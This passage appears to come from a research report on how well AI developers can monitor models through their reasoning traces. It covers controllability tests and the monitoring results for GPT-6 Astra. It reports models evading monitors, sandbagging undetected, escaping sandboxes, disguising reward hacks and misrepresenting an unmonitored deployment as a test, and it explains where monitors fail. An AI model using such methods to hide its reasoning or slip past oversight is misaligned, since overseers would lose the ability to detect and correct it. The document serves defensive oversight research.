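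Motives inferred from written reasoning are still uncertain, but an investigator can spend days comparing many agents' traces with their messages and commands, whereas the reviewer model has to reach a verdict during the run.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published accounts of how they oversee agents inside their companies. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison in Spanish, reports that these two companies and OpenAI all rely on reading their models' reasoning and consider this evidence fragile. Pachocki (2026) explains in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI expects it to get weaker.

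Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a separate monitor that searches training data for reward hacking. The company says it does not train its models against that monitor, and OpenAI has made the same choice. When its models are used internally, Anthropic reviews the transcripts afterward with monitors that are weaker than the models they watch.

Anthropic reviews some traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%. If it picks transcripts independently at that rate, an incident would have to span about 350 transcripts for the sample to have an even chance of including one of them. At the 5% rate that OpenAI applies to activity its probes don't flag, 14 would be enough. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models accessed real systems without authorisation during tests, were in the traffic it only sampled. In October, METR reviewed the August report and concluded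 that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards.

Outside researchers may soon be able to test some of OpenAI's claims more directly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind any such subversion would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

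## Repeating the measurements as models change

OpenAI tests its monitors on records from models it has already trained, then uses them on newer models whose reasoning may look different. In March 2026, the company reported that reasoning models had very little control over what they wrote in their traces. By September it had released GPT-6 Astra, which can write a thousand tokens of reasoning in a form the user specifies and still solve the problem. A developer who measured the value of the trace in March would have had an outdated result by September.

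### Low controllability in March

Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning trace. Low controllability helps a judge, because a model that can't keep a particular word out of its trace when a user asks will probably also struggle to leave out a plan to tamper with the tests.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this control. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words relevant to the problem or adding a given word to every sentence. The problems cover science, general knowledge, tool use and software repair. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

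Across 13 reasoning models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often failed even when they understood the instruction. GPT-5.2 Thinking was told not to use the word "XOR". It used the word, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times while working out what to do.

Larger open models had somewhat more control, but models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning also seemed to help the judge, as the control score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell by more than a factor of ten over its training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores only slightly.

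OpenAI said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and described the test as an early warning. The test is indirect, because following a user's instruction about style is different from hiding misconduct without being asked. OpenAI promised to publish controllability alongside monitorability in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reported both for GPT-5.6.

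### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later the score was much higher. OpenAI reports that, when traces ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9%. Control improved on all eight types of instruction.

The comparison holds length roughly constant because a longer trace gives the model more chances to slip. If a model complies in each 100-token passage with probability $p$, independently of the others, it complies throughout $n$ passages with probability $p^n$. At 1,000 tokens, the three scores correspond to a slip in about 5% of passages for Astra, 17% for Sol and 33% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. At 5,000 tokens, Astra would comply throughout only about 8% of the time. Real slips aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why long traces can remain useful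 to a judge that needs only one incriminating sentence.

A high score can also reflect control that doesn't harm monitoring. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra worked through a physics problem in alternating capital and lowercase letters, but the calculation was still readable. In another, it answered a trivia question while writing about sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace. That trace would have been useless to a judge, but the question needed little or no written reasoning.

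The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar change with its own test, reported in OpenAI's Astra card. Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. These figures are much higher than OpenAI's, so a developer tracking controllability has to keep the same test and the same range of lengths. Switching tests between releases could make controllability appear to rise sharply or hide a real rise.

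### The three views in ordinary conditions

Controllability measures what a model can do when asked. To measure how well a judge could monitor Astra when nobody had asked the model to hide anything, OpenAI used the suite from Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. OpenAI plotted g-mean², the score that combines recall with the true-negative rate, against length.

| What the judge received | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
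|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Judges that saw the reasoning still did substantially better than judges that saw only actions, but the trace contributed less than before. In an invented example, the actions reveal 50 of Sol's 100 violations and the trace reveals another 35. For Astra, the actions reveal 60 and the trace adds only 15. The action-only judge now catches 10 more violations and the judge that sees both catches 10 fewer, so a developer who tracked only one judge would get the wrong impression of the other.

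Much of the fall in the reasoning-only score came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. On three groups of tasks, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. But if short traces are harder to judge and Astra writes more of them, the judge still misses more of its hacks, even if a comparison at equal length shows no difference.

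Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra is more likely to intentionally conceal or disguise its reasoning. The results from ordinary conditions support a weaker claim. OpenAI attributes most of the loss to brevity and says that Astra's euphemisms for hacks aren't necessarily deliberate. On two groups of tasks, however, the loss persisted in longer traces. In those tasks, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change.

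### Why actions can become easier to judge

One of those two groups is health questions that test whether a patient's opinion influences the model's answer. Astra's trace tended to give an argument that looked independent of the opinion, while its final answer acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. The action-only judge reads the final answer, so its recall rose on these questions, while the reasoning-only judge did worse. OpenAI counts this as a real improvement in how openly the model explains its answers.

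A capable model may need fewer written steps to plan a change to a file, but it still has to change the file. If a task requires certain commands, the record will include them no matter how short the reasoning becomes.

Some of the improvement has less encouraging explanations. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them in a more conspicuous place. On two other groups of tasks, OpenAI attributes the difference to the judge's mistakes about Sol, which it blames on confusing passages in Sol's reasoning traces. This is puzzling because an action-only judge shouldn't have received those traces. Until OpenAI clarifies this, those two results are poor evidence that Astra's actions are easier to judge.

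Deliberate underperformance remains the exception, since an intentional error still looks like an accidental one. If the intention no longer appears in the reasoning trace, the judge can't infer it from the commands.

### When the model tries to avoid detection

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and, in some conditions, to hide the misbehavior. These tests measure the model's ability to evade a judge, not how often it would try.

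| Test | Judge with reasoning only | Judge with reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a decoy server | Caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when it did | Caught every successful attack |
| Sabotaging simulated company services | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did | Almost no successful evasion of a sensitive, purpose-built judge |
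| Escaping a sandbox | Astra could evade it, especially at low reasoning effort | No successful evasion |
| Underperforming on multiple-choice questions while hiding it | Caught under 11% of cases for Astra and nearly all for Sol | OpenAI's first-layer production monitor caught almost none for either model |
| Underperforming on software tasks while hiding it | Caught none | The same production monitor caught 2.1% |

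In the decoy-server test, Astra wrote much less reasoning once the prompt mentioned a judge that read only the trace, even though nobody asked it to hide its reasoning. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts contained no written reasoning. A developer who tests a judge without mentioning monitoring in the prompt could therefore overestimate the judge's recall on a model that has learned, from its prompt or its training data, that someone reads its traces.

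The full view worked well against attacks that required conspicuous actions. It was less reliable in OpenAI's production system, which sometimes rated Astra's sabotage too low in priority to alert the security team immediately. In one episode, Astra also got past the purpose-built judge by presenting an unmonitored deployment as a permitted test.

Sandbagging was much harder to catch. The production monitor did poorly partly because OpenAI built it for a broader purpose than detecting sandbagging. But the specialised judge that read Astra's reasoning also failed when the model was trying to hide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

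OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal substantial reasoning inside unrelated text. It asked the model to secretly solve a difficult mathematics problem during a software task, using problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A full-view judge always noticed. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, points out that this judge knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than looking for an unknown kind of misconduct. The commentary also objects that a model planning misconduct can write useful notes without writing down the plan. This is close to the distinction Bürger and colleagues drew between needing to reason about a task and needing to reason about the misconduct itself.

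### Work done without written reasoning

A model's ability to work without a reasoning trace limits what a judge can learn from one. AISI measured this ability with mathematics competition problems that the model had to answer without writing any reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for problems that the model solves half the time. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times as long.

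AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks with its reasoning switched off, including tasks where it had to give a number immediately and couldn't move its working into a tool call or a longer answer. So a clean trace from Astra is weaker evidence of honest work than the same trace from Sol when the hack is one that a person could devise in a few minutes.

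AISI found Astra's written reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models. A reader could generally follow it, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read in later turns of a long task, where it may be most useful to a training-time judge. Outside evaluators often received summaries instead of full traces, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long cybersecurity simulations. AISI's findings concern abilities that would help Astra evade a judge, but AISI did not test whether Astra could do so in practice.

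### GPT-6.2 Astra

According to the system card as quoted by thezvi, the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Judges that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on most alignment evaluations were similar to its predecessor's.

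Evaluation awareness makes all of these measurements harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave or write differently in it. When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and Sol continue the same recorded coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. These figures count only awareness that the model put into words, so a model that writes less could score lower even if it is aware more often.

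A new model can also change the result by becoming the judge. GPT-6.2 Astra was the judge that missed 19% of violations from the actions and 51% with the reasoning added. A developer who upgrades the judge and the trained model together can't tell which of them caused a change in recall. To separate the two, both judges have to read episodes from both models. Here are invented recall figures at the same false-positive rate:

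| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes from the old model | 85% | 89% |
| Episodes from the new model | 70% | 74% |

Comparing only the old pair with the new pair would show a fall from 85% to 74%. The full table shows that the new model caused a 15-point fall, which the new judge's 4-point improvement partly hid.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's staff mainly attribute the decline to greater capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the March post on controllability, attributing it to "a jump in intelligence". According to Bensinger, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters that it gets harder to understand what models can do as they become more capable. A model that needs fewer written steps leaves less for a judge to read, and it may also have more capacity left to control its wording.

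OpenAI's main published evidence is that Astra's controllability rose along with its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is also "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the trace took place, and "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the difference in controllability. The card doesn't present the experiments behind these two conclusions, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

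Critics suspect recurrent depth, a design in which the network passes its internal results through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Results from the upper layers can then return to the lower ones without being written as text, so the model can do more consecutive steps before it has to write anything.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), the issue became public when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that increases capability but hides reasoning. Pachocki called the report confused, but gave no details and did not deny that the model used greater depth. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes this has had minimal effect on monitorability.

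The commentary argues that capability alone can't explain such a large change. Its author would have expected Astra, given its general ability, to have a no-reasoning time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not about 30. That estimate is informal, and contaminated test problems could account for part of the excess. But OpenAI's correlation doesn't rule out recurrence, because extra internal processing would also be expected to improve work without written reasoning and so produce the same correlation.

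OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model's architecture normally stays the same. This timing is some evidence that recurrence was not the whole cause. Recurrence could still have mattered if it added unwritten computation that training could shape.

The same rise leads critics to suspect unintended training pressure. Reinforcement learning appeared to reduce controllability in March but increased it in Astra. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the March result came from one small model trained on mathematics. If that model's traces grew longer during training, length alone might explain part of the drop. Still, OpenAI's denial covers only direct grading of the traces. Drori, Marks and colleagues showed that penalties on the output can also change the reasoning. A reward for brevity could likewise shorten traces without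 any grader reading them. According to the commentary, newer models' training text may also include many descriptions of AI companies monitoring reasoning.

It also points to Anthropic's models, which had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did before Astra, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally exposed traces to its reward function. The difference fits the hypothesis, but the two companies' models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

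It also argues that monitorability fell mainly in tests where an honest trace would make the model look bad, such as those on destructive actions. OpenAI's comparison at equal length only partly answers this. It shows that many clues were missing because the traces were short, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote so little in those tests.

A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with recurrent depth and one without, and compare them at similar levels of capability. Another would repeat the reinforcement learning with protections against spillover from output rewards. If recurrence or spillover is part of the cause, a developer can remove the recurrence or repair the reward. If greater capability is the only cause, the commentary predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will last less than a year unless someone finds a way to improve it.

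### A schedule for repeating the measurements

A developer can notice that the trace is becoming less useful without settling the dispute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: the company trains and tests a model in isolation, then lets employees use it, and finally releases it. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The moves between stages are natural times to repeat the measurements. But Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, so a developer that measured only at the start and end of training could discover the change too late to protect the episodes in between.

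The following schedule covers the properties that changed with Astra.

| What to measure | When | Result that should reduce reliance on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of traces and share that are empty | Throughout training | Traces shrink while the model completes the same tasks |
| Recall with actions only and with everything, at the same false-positive rate | Before reinforcement learning, at regular intervals during it, at the end and before each deployment | Full-view recall falls, or its advantage over actions disappears |
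| Controllability, with the same instructions and trace lengths | At the same checkpoints | Control rises at the lengths the model usually writes |
| Success at tasks and known hacks with reasoning switched off | At the same checkpoints | The model can carry out the hacks without writing |
| Recall with and without a notice that a judge reads the trace | Late in training and before each deployment | Recall falls or traces shorten when the notice appears |
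| Old and new judges on episodes from old and new models | Whenever the judge or its prompt changes | The new judge loses recall when it also receives the reasoning |

The developer should repeat the comparison of views after changing the architecture, the reward or the usual reasoning effort. Each checkpoint also needs new honest episodes to set the cut-offs.

The comparison of views takes the most work because it needs many confirmed hacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 85% to 75%, a developer needs about 250 independent hacks from each checkpoint. If 2% of episodes are hacks, that means 12,500 episodes per checkpoint. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 900 hacks from each. Impossible tasks can supply more hacks, but the model may recognise such tasks as tests, so the set should include hacks from ordinary training, confirmed by comparing files or rerunning the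 original tests. Trace lengths take almost no effort to record, and a developer can use them to decide when to run the comparison early.

A rise in controllability alone is a reason to test further, since a model may be able to hide its reasoning without doing so. If recall falls for a judge that sees only the reasoning but stays high for one with the full view, as in Astra's sandbox test, the developer can keep training but should stop treating a clean trace as evidence of good behaviour. If a judge with the full view no longer catches more than one that sees only actions, routine flags should come from actions and environment checks. The traces would still be worth storing for investigations. Infobae reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack would have been much harder without them.

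If recall falls in every view, no other judge can take over, and the developer has to depend on isolation and environment checks. It then has good reason to pause the run until these are strong enough. OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that alignment generalises, but it doesn't specify the limit in the card. Setting a figure before training would make it harder to relax the standard once an expensive model is finished.

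Test results can be misleading. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, the judge caught fewer of its hacks, but asking it to be more monitorable didn't help the judge catch more. A model could therefore deliberately lower its score but apparently not raise it, so a sudden good result is less suspicious than it might otherwise be. However, a model could still behave well only in the tests it recognises.

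The developer can check for deliberate underperformance by comparing scores between checkpoints instead of judging single episodes. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Sampling error on a test of that size is about 2 percentage points, so the drop would be detectable if the earlier score was trustworthy. The comparison would miss a model that had underperformed at every checkpoint, because its score would not drop.
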